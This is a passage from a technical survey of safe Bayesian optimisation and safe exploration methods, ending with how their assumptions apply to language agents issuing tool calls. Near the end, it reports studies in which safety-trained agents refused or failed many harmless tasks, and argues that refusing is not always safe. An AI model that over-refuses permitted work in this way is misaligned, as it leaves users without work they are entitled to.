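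More data makes the error worse. After 100 repeats of each of the three trials, the uncertainty is below 0.01, so the combination would be certified even with a multiplier of 40. Raising the norm bound B doesn't help either, because f contains an interaction that no sum of one-variable functions can produce, so f has no finite norm under the additive kernel. LoSBO would stay safe because it certifies using only readings and a Lipschitz constant, but the additive model would not enlarge its certified set.

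Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, offer a repair for models that are slightly wrong. If the true function is never more than m away from some function that fits the assumptions, the multiplier βₜ grows to

βₜ + m·√t / s

where s is the standard deviation of the noise that the model assumes. The closest additive function in the example is off by 0.15 at the corners, so m = 0.15. The added term widens the bound at (1, 1) by about 0.45, however often the algorithm repeats its three trials. That is more than the predicted margin of 0.4, so the algorithm correctly refuses to certify the combination.

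However, the user has to know m, which measures the interaction that the model leaves out. Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that adapts to an unknown m, but its guarantee limits the performance lost over time and does not keep individual trials safe.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) avoids assumptions about f by raising β after violations, like the adaptive rule described earlier. If violations build up too fast, β becomes infinite and the algorithm certifies only the safe seed. The share of unsafe trials therefore cannot exceed the chosen risk tolerance α if safety is measured without noise, even if the kernel is wrong. In the example, the algorithm could learn that raising both gains is dangerous by trying it, which would use up one of the permitted violations.

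In ordinary optimisation, a wrong grouping of variables can improve results. Kandasamy and colleagues tested a function of 40 variables whose true groups had 18 variables each. A model with the correct groups did worse than models with small, incorrect ones, partly because large groups need more data. Good optimisation results are therefore weak evidence that a grouping is correct enough for a safety certificate.

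### Can an algorithm learn the grouping safely?

A machine's design sometimes suggests how to group its parameters. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the drone's controllers for different axes separately, with two gains each. The motor's gains are harder to separate because each controller's output feeds into the next, so the gains are likely to interact.

Without such knowledge, the algorithm has to infer the groups from data. There are 654,729,075 ways to divide 20 variables into ten pairs. Kandasamy and colleagues try a small random selection of groupings and keep the one that best explains the measurements. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups* (Rolland, Scarlett and colleagues, 2018) uses a graph linking any two variables that share a group, with 190 possible links for 20 variables, and adds or removes one link at a time by random sampling.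 Both methods begin with measurements at random actions, which safe exploration does not allow. *Batched High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Structural Kernel Learning* (2017) found that the amount of data needed to recover the true groups increases with dimension.

A safe algorithm could instead look for interactions among actions that an ordinary kernel has already certified near the seed. But interactions are hard to detect there. In the two-gain example, raising both gains to 0.1 changes f by only 0.006 more than the sum of the two separate changes. With noise of 0.05, measuring that difference to a standard error of 0.003 takes about 1,100 repeats at each of four actions, or 4,400 trials for one pair of gains. Checking all 190 pairs of 20 variables this way could take more than 800,000 trials.

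Some interactions can't be detected from data near the seed. If the interaction in the example began only once both gains exceeded 0.5, every trial with either gain at 0.5 or below would fit the additive model perfectly. Ziomek and Bou-Ammar (2023), in *Are Random Decompositions all we need in High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation?*, showed this problem with a function of two variables that looks like a simple sum except in one corner. A method that learned its grouping from data outside that corner inferred that the variables were independent and got stuck at a local peak. This error only hurt performance in their tests, but a safe algorithm would be especially prone to it because it collects all its early data close to the seed.

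Ziomek and Bou-Ammar draw a new random grouping in each round instead of learning one. Each draw links variables in pairs without forming a closed loop. This worked well for optimisation, where a bad grouping in one round does little harm. With 20 variables, a draw contains at most 19 of the 190 possible pairs, so any particular interaction is missing from at least nine draws in ten. A certificate based on a single draw would therefore usually leave out the interaction that mattered.

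### What it costs to include more interactions

A model can still include interactions between variables. Rolland and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so a variable can interact with several others without putting them all in one large group. A model can also include every pair, or every group of three. Krause and Ong's inequality extends to overlapping groups, so we can use it to estimate how much these choices increase the bound. The table assumes 20 variables, squared-exponential kernels and a million trials, and sets omitted constants to one.

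| Model | Number of terms | Bound on information gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate pairs | 10 | 27,000 |
| All pairs | 190 | 510,000 |
| All groups of three | 1,140 | 42 million |
| One function of all 20 variables | 1 | about 10²⁴ |

The bound on information is about 19 times as large with all pairs as with ten separate pairs, but it is still below 2.3 million nats, the most that a million measurements could reveal. With all groups of three, the bound is far above that maximum, so it doesn't guarantee any saving at this number of trials.

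Computing time also rises. Rolland and colleagues choose the next action with a method whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest set of variables that are all linked to each other. The method may first have to add links, which can make this set larger. If the model includes all pairs, the set contains all 20 variables. With ten possible values per variable, an exact search might have to consider 10²⁰ combinations.

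An all-pairs model would represent the interaction between the two gains in the example. It could still certify an unsafe combination of three gains if every pair were safe, just as three tool calls can be harmless in pairs but harmful together. Zheng and colleagues use orders 2 to 4, which leaves out interactions among five or more of the drone's nine gains. The only evidence that these higher-order interactions don't matter is the fit to 36 measured settings.

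## Can a high-dimensional problem be searched safely in a low-dimensional space?

An additive model keeps every parameter but restricts how they interact. Embedding methods instead search a space with fewer coordinates and convert each point into a full list of parameter values. Like LineBO, they work better when the function has a low effective dimension, meaning that it varies in only a few independent directions.

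### Random embeddings

*Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Hutter and colleagues, 2013) described REMBO, which chooses the small space at random. With D parameters and a small space of d coordinates, REMBO works as follows.

1. Draw a matrix A with D rows and d columns, filled with independent standard normal numbers.
2. Run ordinary Bayesian optimisation over points y in the small space.
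3. To evaluate a point y, try the action x = Ay.

If the effective dimension dₑ is no greater than d, then with probability 1 every action x has a counterpart y in the small space with f(Ay) = f(x). The small space therefore contains an optimum, and the user does not need to know which directions matter. For example, suppose f has two parameters but depends only on x₂. Any line through the origin that isn't horizontal passes through every value of x₂, so a search along that line can find the best one.

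Wang, Hutter and colleagues tested REMBO on a function with a billion parameters, only two of which affected its value, and it did as well as it had with 25 parameters. They also used it to tune a program that recognises body parts in images, whose 14 settings all seemed to matter. With d = 3, REMBO beat random search but not standard Bayesian optimisation.

### Points that map outside the allowed range

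The theorem does not account for the limits on real parameters. Suppose both parameters must lie between −1 and 1, and A maps y to (2y, 0.5y). Reaching x₂ = 0.8 requires y = 1.6, which gives the action (3.2, 0.8). REMBO replaces an action outside the limits with the nearest one inside them, here (1, 0.8). This leaves f unchanged if f depends only on x₂, but if f depended on x₁ + x₂, the replacement would change that sum from 4 to 1.8.

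The user must also choose how much of the small space to search. Wang, Hutter and colleagues proved that, for a box from −1 to 1 and relevant directions parallel to the axes, an optimum lies within dₑ/ε of the origin with probability at least 1 − ε. For dₑ = 2 and ε = 0.05, that radius is 40. In practice, they searched only from −√d to √d in each coordinate. In one test with d = 2, this smaller region missed the optimum in 13 of 50 runs. At that rate, four independent matrices would all miss it only about 0.5% of the time. *On the choice of the low-dimensional domain for global optimization* (2017) found that a poor choice of region can make the search inefficient.

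*Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Letham, Calandra and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly all points map outside the box when the small space has more than two dimensions. With 100 parameters, a point at distance 1 from the origin lands inside with probability 0.683¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Moving the outside points to the box's surface distorts the function so much that a standard Gaussian process may not fit it. The paper's method, ALEBO, searches only points that land inside. Under this restriction, if six of 100 parameters matter, the small space needs about 12 dimensions for a 50% chance of containing an optimum and about 20 for near certainty.

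HeSBO, an earlier method, avoids the problem by making each parameter a copy of one coordinate of the small space, with a random sign. However, two relevant parameters may copy the same coordinate, and the search then cannot vary them separately. With six relevant parameters and 12 coordinates, all six get different coordinates only 22% of the time. *Increasing the Scope as You Learn* (Papenmeier, Nardi and Poloczek, 2023) introduces BAxUS, which spreads the parameters evenly over the coordinates and splits coordinates as the search proceeds, so that it can eventually search the full space.

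More recent work also tries to avoid guessing one fixed subspace. Wen and Franzon (2025), in *Adaptive Linear Embedding for Nonstationary High-Dimensional Optimization*, address the limitation of using a single embedding for the whole space. Qian, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension*, start with few dimensions and add more when progress stalls.

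### What a safety limit adds

A safe search has to start from the safe seed, but a random plane through the centre of the box almost never contains it. The algorithm can solve this by shifting the plane to pass through the seed x₀ and searching actions of the form x₀ + Ay. It would also have to give up the random starting points that these methods normally use.

Every point in the shifted plane that maps inside the box is an ordinary action. SafeOpt's safety proof therefore still applies if the algorithm computes its certificates from the full actions and the original assumptions hold. The safety proof doesn't require a low effective dimension.

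To find the best safe action, the small space must have enough dimensions to capture how both performance and safety vary. If performance varies in two directions and safety in three others, the small space needs at least five dimensions to reproduce every combination of the two. If it has enough dimensions and the box does not cut off any of the relevant points, it contains a stretched copy of the whole safe region. SafeOpt could then move around the U-shaped region that trapped the line search.

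The certificates would still be conservative. With 1,000 parameters and 40 relevant directions, the relevant part of a typical random step is about a fifth of the step's length, since √(40/1,000) = 0.2. A Lipschitz rule based on the full distance therefore certifies steps about five times too short. Allowing longer steps would require an upper bound on the effective dimension. Underestimating that dimension could cause a safety violation, whereas in ordinary optimisation it only risks missing the optimum.

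None of the random-embedding methods above has a proof that its trials are safe. ALEBO can handle unknown limits by fitting a separate model to each one in the same small space, but its trials may break those limits during the search. The closest method with a safety proof is the safe version of LineBO by Kirschner and colleagues, which searches random one-dimensional subspaces. Searching subspaces with more dimensions could be more efficient. In an ordinary optimisation test with 100 parameters, six of them relevant, Letham and colleagues found that ALEBO was among the best methods, while three versions of LineBO did worse than evenly spread trial points.

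In 2021, *Opening the Black Box* used low-compute simulations, rather than random selection, to find subspaces likely to contain good policies before starting a SafeOpt-type search. The method tuned a 48-parameter policy for a quadrotor. A poor simulation could exclude the best policy, but the safety of the trials would still depend on the certificates used in the search.

### HdSafeBO's optimistic test

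Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, knew of no earlier work on safety during a search over hundreds of variables. Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, repeats these steps:

1. Encode all past actions in a smaller space and fit Gaussian processes for performance and safety.
2. Draw a cube, called the trust region, around the best safe action so far.
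3. Keep the points in the cube whose upper bound on safety, μ + βσ, is at or above the limit.
4. Draw a random performance function from the model, find its best point among those kept, decode that point into a full action and try it.
5. Enlarge the cube after repeated successes and shrink it after repeated failures. An unsafe trial counts as a failure.

Step 3 is far more permissive than SafeOpt, which requires the lower bound to be above the limit. Suppose the limit is 0 and the prediction for an action is −0.9, with an uncertainty of 0.5. With β = 2, the upper bound is −0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so HdSafeBO may try the action even though it has only a 3.6% chance of being safe under the model.

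Trust regions come from TuRBO, a method for ordinary optimisation that handles dozens of parameters. They keep the search local but do not certify anything. In 325 dimensions, a corner of a cubic trust region is 18 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, 2026) shows that TuRBO's local model can also become too complex or too simple as the dimension and the cube's size change. An overly simple model is more dangerous because it can underestimate uncertainty.

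The guarantee for each trial follows from the Gaussian process. Wei and colleagues use α for the required probability that a trial is safe, so a higher α is stricter here. They assume that the safety function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Its value at a given action, given the data so far, then follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The value is at least μ + βσ with probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An action that passes the test is therefore safe with probability at least α if

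Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α

| β | Guaranteed probability that a trial is safe |
|---|---|
| 16 | less than 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −2.33 | 99% |
| −4.11 | 99.998% |

A positive β is valid only when α is below one half. For a higher α, β has to be negative, which turns the upper bound into the cautious lower bound that SafeOpt uses. Keeping a whole run of 500 trials safe with 99% probability would require a β of about −4.11, if we add up the failure probabilities of the individual trials.

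Wei and colleagues set β to 2 in their main experiments, so the formal guarantee was only that each trial had at least a 2.3% chance of being safe. The chance is much higher for actions well inside the safe region.

They also bound the total violation V, which adds up how far each unsafe trial falls below the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, after T trials,

E[V] ≤ (1 − α) · √(C · T · b · γ), with b = 2·ln(N·T²π² / (6δ))

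N is the number of available actions, γ is the information gain, and C is the same constant as in the StageOpt bound. The average violation per trial approaches zero if γ grows more slowly than T. But for N = 10,000, T = 500, γ = 50, δ = 0.01 and a noise level of 0.1, the bound is about 1,490. Even if all 500 trials were unsafe, each falling short of the limit by 1, the total violation would be 500, which is within the bound.

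### What the embedding has to preserve

The guarantee carries over to the original actions if the embedding preserves distances and the kernel depends only on distance. The Gaussian process then makes the same predictions in both spaces.

A map from 1,000 dimensions to 50 can preserve every distance between actions that lie in a 50-dimensional plane, but no map can do so for the whole space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such a plane by keeping the directions in which a data set varies most. PCA preserves distances between decoded actions exactly, but past actions outside the plane can still make the model's predictions wrong.

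Suppose the safety function is 1 − x₁ + 2x₂, values below 0.4 are unsafe, and the first trial is at (1, 0.5), where the value is 1. If PCA discards x₂ and the decoder always sets it to 0, the model stores this safe reading under x₁ = 1. But the decoder turns x₁ = 1 into the action (1, 0), which has a value of 0 and is unsafe.

Wei and colleagues suggest using PCA when the number of components exceeds the effective dimension. Meeting that condition is not enough to ensure safety, because PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, not by their effect on safety. A parameter that barely changed in past trials may still be dangerous to change, or to reset to its average.

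A small effect from the discarded directions is manageable if the user can bound it. Qian and colleagues use a relaxed effective dimension, which requires only that projecting an action onto the subspace changes f by at most ε. The values of f at two actions with the same projection then differ by at most 2ε. A rule like LoSBO's could subtract 2ε from each reading, but the user would have to know ε.

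For electrical stimulation, Wei and colleagues used a neural network trained to roughly preserve distances. Distances before and after encoding had a correlation of 0.973, compared with 0.892 for a conventional network of the same type. A correlation of 0.973 still leaves a typical error of about 23% of the spread in distances, and errors for particular pairs could be large.

Such errors can matter even with the cautious bound. One example uses a squared-exponential kernel with unit variance, a safety limit of 0 and a single noise-free reading of 1. With a margin of two standard deviations, the algorithm certifies actions up to 0.47 length-scales away, where the chance of a violation is 2.3%. That chance rises to 5.2% if the true distance is 20% longer than the encoded one, and to 20% if it is twice as long.

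Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect embedding can lead to unsafe trials and recommend checking distances before the search. The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* would be less sensitive to this problem, because its limit on the share of violations holds even if the kernel is wrong.

### How safe the trials were

Wei and colleagues tested HdSafeBO in simulation and with a patient. In every test, the chosen safety limit or set of available actions already made many trials safe.

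| Test | Coordinates before and after embedding | Safety without the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 1,000 to 50 | about 77% of random actions, if the variance is 1 |
| Simulated hand | 3,575 to 325 | limit set at the average landing speed in random trials |
| Simulated spinal stimulation | 17 settings, drawn as a 728-pixel map, to 16 | nearly half of the settings |
| Stimulation of one patient | same type of embedding | only settings consistent with clinical experience |

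The synthetic functions had an effective dimension of 40. Over 100 runs, 81% of HdSafeBO's samples were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for competing methods, and it found better actions. SafeOpt could not expand beyond its initial points. The competing methods were therefore about as safe as random sampling, and HdSafeBO was only slightly safer. Each run had 500 samples, including 200 initial points. If 77% of the initial points were safe, then about 84% of the points HdSafeBO selected after that were safe.

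In the hand simulation, a policy used 65 observations to control 55 muscles and turn a bottle upright. The safety function was the speed at which the bottle landed if the hand dropped it. PCA replaced the 55 muscles with five patterns of coordinated muscle activity, which cut the policy from 3,575 parameters to 325. None of the other methods improved the policy in the full space. In the reduced space, they learned more slowly than HdSafeBO and tried more unsafe policies. PCA needed 107,439 recordings of muscle activity from an agent already trained in the simulator. On a real arm, those recordings would have to come from earlier trials, which would need their own safety precautions.

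Wei and colleagues also varied β between 0 and 16 in this task. Raising β made safety at most slightly worse, although the guaranteed probability fell from 50% to almost nothing. The formula therefore explains little of the observed safety. But removing the test entirely caused more unsafe choices early in the search, and removing the trust region made both safety and performance worse.

The clinical trial involved one paraplegic patient with electrodes implanted at the spinal cord. After 132 initial trials with typical therapeutic settings, the team ran 504 more over a month, 441 of them recommended by HdSafeBO. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three recommended settings were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or physical damage.

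Three violations in 441 recommendations is a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2% if the trials were independent. That rate is far better than the formal guarantee, but clinical restrictions on the settings probably account for much of the difference, and therapists supervised every trial. Wei and colleagues warn that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. The earlier StageOpt trial, which used cautious lower bounds, had no unsafe patterns in 564 trials, but its patients and equipment were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

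A violation rate of 0.7% may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a sudden leg movement. It would be too high if one violation could injure the patient, because 441 independent trials at that rate would have about a 95% chance of at least one violation. A stricter guarantee would require a negative β. The published tests of β used only zero and positive values, so they don't show whether HdSafeBO could still make progress if each trial had to be safe with 99% probability.

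## Do the proofs carry over to agents controlled by neural networks?

The certificates described so far assume that every trial starts from the same conditions. When an agent explores on its own, however, each action changes the state in which it must choose the next. An action can therefore respect the safety limit but lead to a state where every further action would break that limit.

### A safe step with no way back

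Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this situation. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, moves between a finite number of states. It knows where each action leads, but not which states are safe. A new state has to pass three checks before the agent may enter it:

- Safety: the state satisfies SafeOpt's rule for joining the certified set.
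- Reachability: a single action leads there from the certified set.
- Returnability: a path through safe states leads from there back to the certified set.

The SafeMDP experiments used a simulated rover and height data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the experiments used a limit of 25°, a rise of 0.47 metres per square. If the next square is 0.6 metres lower, the rover may drive down, but driving back up would exceed the limit. SafeMDP therefore allows the move only if it can certify another way out.

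The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the returnability check soon reached a state with no safe path onwards. A version without the safety limit crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the rover's route is safe. In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set the lower bound 1.4 standard deviations below the prediction instead of using the theorem's bounds, aiming for safety at each step rather than over the whole run. With δ = 0.01 and an information gain of 50, the lower bound after 525 trials would be about 4,400 standard deviations below the prediction under the 2016 formula, and 11.5 under the newer formula with B = R = 1.

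### Trying an uncertain policy with a backup ready

A sequence of actions also lets the operator interrupt a trial before anything goes wrong. SafeOpt doesn't interrupt trials, so it can never test a setting that is separated from the known safe settings by unsafe ones.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses interruptions to cross such gaps. It first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state. It then learns which other states are ones from which a known controller can keep the system safe. Finally, it tries controllers that it cannot certify, and switches to a known one if the system reaches the edge of the region where recovery is certain. If a trial ends without a switch, the new controller is safe, and SafeOpt can explore around it.

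With probability at least 1 − δ, no trial breaks the limit at any moment. GoSafe also finds the best controller overall if that controller's path stays away from the edge of the recoverable region.

GoSafe tuned two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum. It found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A standard method that only discourages violations found a similar controller much faster, in 28 and 18 iterations, but failed 10 and 7 times, respectively.

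GoSafe builds its certified set from pairs of a controller and a starting state, so it needs a grid over both. A grid over two gains and six state variables, with 50 points per axis, would have about 4 × 10¹³ points.

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, removed the grid over states. If a controller completes a safe run, it is also a safe backup from every state it passed through, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller. GoSafeOpt therefore stores each visited state together with the controller in use. While it tests an uncertain controller, it lets the trial continue at state x only if some stored controller a, with stored state x′, satisfies

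ℓ(a) ≥ L · (‖x − x′‖ + Δ)

where ℓ(a) is the lower bound on that controller's safety margin, L is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state, and Δ is the farthest the system can move between two measurements. With ℓ = 0.5, L = 2 and Δ = 0.05, the trial may continue within 0.2 of the stored state.

The method can handle a large state because the Gaussian process covers only the tuned parameters and the time for each distance check grows linearly with the number of state variables. But a safe run traces only a thin path through a six-dimensional state space, and a new controller triggers the backup if it strays too far from all such paths. A larger state can therefore make exploration more conservative, even though it adds little computing time.

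The proof applies to limits on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to a wall. It does not cover limits on a total over the run, because the parts before and after a switch could each stay within the limit while their combined total exceeds it.

In simulation, Sukhija and colleagues tuned two parameters of a robot arm with six state variables, then four parameters with seven state variables. On average, 99.9% of trials were safe in the first task and 100% in the second. On the real arm, they tuned three parameters and had no violations in three runs of 50 trials. These results extend the proofs to larger states, but not to a neural network with thousands of weights to tune.

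### Certifying a policy through a model of the system

A different approach is to learn a model of how the system moves and use it to predict how safe any policy is. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) develops this idea into an algorithm with a proof. The algorithm learns in episodes, and the system returns to a starting state after each one.

1. Fit Gaussian processes to all observed movements of the system. Their confidence bounds define a set of plausible models.
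2. For each policy, find the highest expected cost under any plausible model. Certify the policy if that cost is within the budget.
3. Among the certified policies, run the one whose path could pass through the most uncertain parts of the model.
4. Add the new data and repeat. After enough episodes, switch to the certified policy with the best reward.

ActSafe plans pessimistically about safety and optimistically about how much it can learn. Its theorem assumes that the system and the cost have bounded rates of change, that the noise is Gaussian, that at least one safe policy is available at the start, and that the user knows a bound B on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget.

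The policy can be any continuous function, so it may be a neural network of any size. The relevant dimension is that of the model's inputs, which are the state variables and the controls. As and colleagues bound the number n of exploration episodes by the smallest value that satisfies

n / (γₙ · βₙ⁴) ≥ K · (H + 1) · T⁶ / ε²

Here T is the number of steps per episode, H is the number of times the certified set has to expand, and K stands for the remaining constants. For episodes of 1,000 steps, T⁶ alone is 10¹⁸.

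Since β² grows in proportion to γ, n has to grow faster than γ³. For a Matérn kernel this requires d < ν, a stricter condition than the d < 2ν of the StageOpt bound. For the earlier drone model with 16 inputs, ν would have to exceed 16 instead of 8. If the condition fails, the bound no longer guarantees that ActSafe will find a good policy, but the safety part of the theorem still holds.

That safety part is weaker than SafeOpt's in one respect, because it limits only an average. In the Safety Gym tests, the budget was 25 per 1,000-step episode. In a typical task there, each step inside a hazard zone counts as 1, so a robot that spends 25 steps in hazard zones is still within the budget. The resets also mean that the agent doesn't need a way back within an episode, but only if no episode damages the system for the next.

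### What the version for images replaces

ActSafe first tested its algorithm with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole. The algorithm incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration, but a version that relied on the model's average prediction incurred some. Even in these tests, the implementation estimated the worst case from a limited number of sampled paths instead of searching all plausible models.

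For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced most of what the proof relies on. They kept the pessimistic cost estimate, the reward for exploring uncertain states and the restriction to policies that appear safe.

| Part of the method | In the theorem | In the version for images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gaussian processes with a known norm bound | several neural networks trained on the same task |
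| Uncertainty | bounds valid everywhere with probability 1 − δ | disagreement between the networks |
| Worst-case cost | maximum over all plausible models | predicted cost plus disagreement times a weight set by hand |
| Information about the state | full state | images |
| Start | a policy known to be safe | 200,000 steps of data collection with no safety penalty |
| Choice of policy | exact solution within the certified set | LB-SGD, with slope estimates that may be biased |

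The most serious change is the measure of uncertainty. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction in a region without data, their disagreement is zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives no safety margin. As and colleagues point out that their theory extends to any model with valid bounds, and that methods exist for recalibrating neural networks. Recalibration typically checks how often outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals on available data, but the theorem requires the intervals to be right at every state and action at once, including those the robot has never tried.

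The benchmark also ignores every method's violations during the first 200,000 steps, which are equivalent to 200 full episodes. The team justifies this as a stand-in for data collected under supervision. All baselines got the same warm-up, so the comparison between methods is fair, but it does not show that the methods can learn safely from the first trial.

After the warm-up, ActSafe trained a policy with 750,000 parameters and had far fewer violations than three baselines on the Safety Gym tasks. One baseline, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but was much less safe. In a harder set of tasks, where the robot got little guidance towards its goal, ActSafe exceeded the budget only once. In a test with a simulated humanoid walking between poles, it had fewer violations than an explorer that ignored safety, but still had some. These experiments support pessimism as a design principle, but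 the theorem does not cover them.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unsafe warm-up with a cautious policy trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, can fall back on this policy during every episode.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If we ignore the method's discount on later costs, the agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 5, because the total is 9, but not one with an estimate of 7.

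SOOPER trains the new policy inside a learned model. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over as the fallback, and the new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid situations that trigger the fallback, unless falling back is the better choice.

This design makes the safety proof less dependent on the training method. In ActSafe, a bad solution from the policy optimiser can cause a violation. SOOPER's safety theorem holds for any new policy, however it was trained, because SOOPER checks each action as the agent runs. The guarantee again limits the expected cost of each episode, with probability at least 1 − δ.

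The theorem still assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a norm bound and valid confidence bounds. It also assumes that the prior policy is safe under every model that was plausible at the start, and that the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the optimal policy's from every state. The last condition is hard to meet because the new policy may take the robot to states that did not come up in the prior policy's training.

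The proof also uses a very large penalty for uncertainty. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, six state variables, noise of 0.1 and β = 11.5, the penalty weight is about 39,000. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add 39 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treated this weight as an adjustable setting and found that higher values made violations less likely without much loss of performance.

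A second theorem bounds the reward lost during learning by a multiple of γ^(7/2)·√N after N episodes, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the number of measurements. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore approaches zero only if γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). For a Matérn kernel this requires d < ν/3, so the drone with 16 inputs would need ν above 48. This bound has the advantage of covering performance throughout learning, whereas ActSafe's covers only the policies it finds after exploration.

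The large-scale version of SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks, so, as with ActSafe, the ensemble's disagreement is not guaranteed to give valid bounds. SOOPER's experiments test safety during learning better than ActSafe's do, because they count costs from the first real episode. On five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy with one set of physical properties and continued learning with another. SOOPER's average cost over 128 runs stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks, though individual runs may have exceeded it. No other method whose average cost stayed within the budget clearly outperformed SOOPER.

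For these tasks, the prior policies came from SPiDR, a 2025 method that randomly varies the simulator's physics and adds a penalty where the variations lead to different outcomes. The penalty makes the policy cautious about these variations but doesn't protect against differences that nobody thought to include. The safety theorem assumes that the resulting policy is safe.

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit on average. The result was similar in a second experiment, where the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving. But the car had collected that data under the simulator-trained policy, so the recording depended on an earlier safe policy.

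The proof does not formally cover the race car or the image-based task, because nobody has shown that the networks' uncertainty estimates are valid bounds. Wendl and colleagues list two further open problems: guarantees for particular states instead of average costs, and learning without resets. Both matter for language agents, which can take actions that a reset cannot undo.

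## Which assumptions survive when actions are text and tool calls?

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which a language agent, or agent built on a language model, works. The model reads the user's request and writes a tool call, such as a database command. Software outside the model runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and writes another call, and this repeats until the task is complete.

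Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that typical vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a tool call of 100 tokens can be any of 200,000¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁵³⁰. A grid with ten values per parameter would need 530 parameters to have that many points.

### Why the number of strings settles little

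A model almost never writes most of these strings. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the average entropy of a model's output to calculate the effective number of choices it has at each token. In some models, training to follow instructions cut this number from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. If those values held for 100 tokens, the effective number of strings would fall from about 10¹⁰⁸ to 83 million. However, the rare strings still matter for safety, and Yang and colleagues found that unexpected text in the conversation can raise the number of choices again. A tool call can return such text.

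Many different strings also have the same effect. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used a program to rewrite thousands of tool calls as Python code and as shell commands without changing what they do. An algorithm that could identify equivalent strings could try one and learn about all the others.

The proofs don't rule out long lists of actions either. If the safety function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, the multiplier that Amani and colleagues use rises only from 11.5 for 10²⁰ actions to 49.8 for 10⁵³⁰, again with δ = 0.01 and 1,000 trials. A multiplier of 50 makes certificates very conservative, but an algorithm could still make progress if the kernel correctly linked many actions to one another. It couldn't check every string, but it could have the model write a few hundred candidates and check only those. Whether this works then depends on the five assumptions.

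### A safe seed

Assumption 1 is the easiest to meet. Most agents can refuse, ask the user a question or run a read-only query, and these actions usually do no damage. A person who can answer questions also makes mentor-based algorithms possible.

Refusing is not always safe, though. Li and Zhao (2026) point out in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that refusing leaves the user's task undone. An agent that stops halfway through moving records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Li and Zhao also cite tests in which models trained to resist malicious instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.

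A seed is also useful only if an agent can learn about other actions from it, and a refusal gives almost no information about what a deletion would do. A log of past tool calls that caused no harm would be a better seed, but each call was safe under particular conditions. An agent would need a certified action for every combination of user, permissions and data, just as the drone needed one for every flying speed.

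### Regularity and a missing clause

Assumption 2 requires similar actions to have similar effects. Consider two database commands:

- `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 52;`
- `DELETE FROM orders;`

Removing the WHERE clause from a SQL command that deletes one row makes it delete every row in the table. A safe algorithm must not certify the shorter command on the grounds that the longer one did no harm, so its kernel has to assign the two a low similarity.

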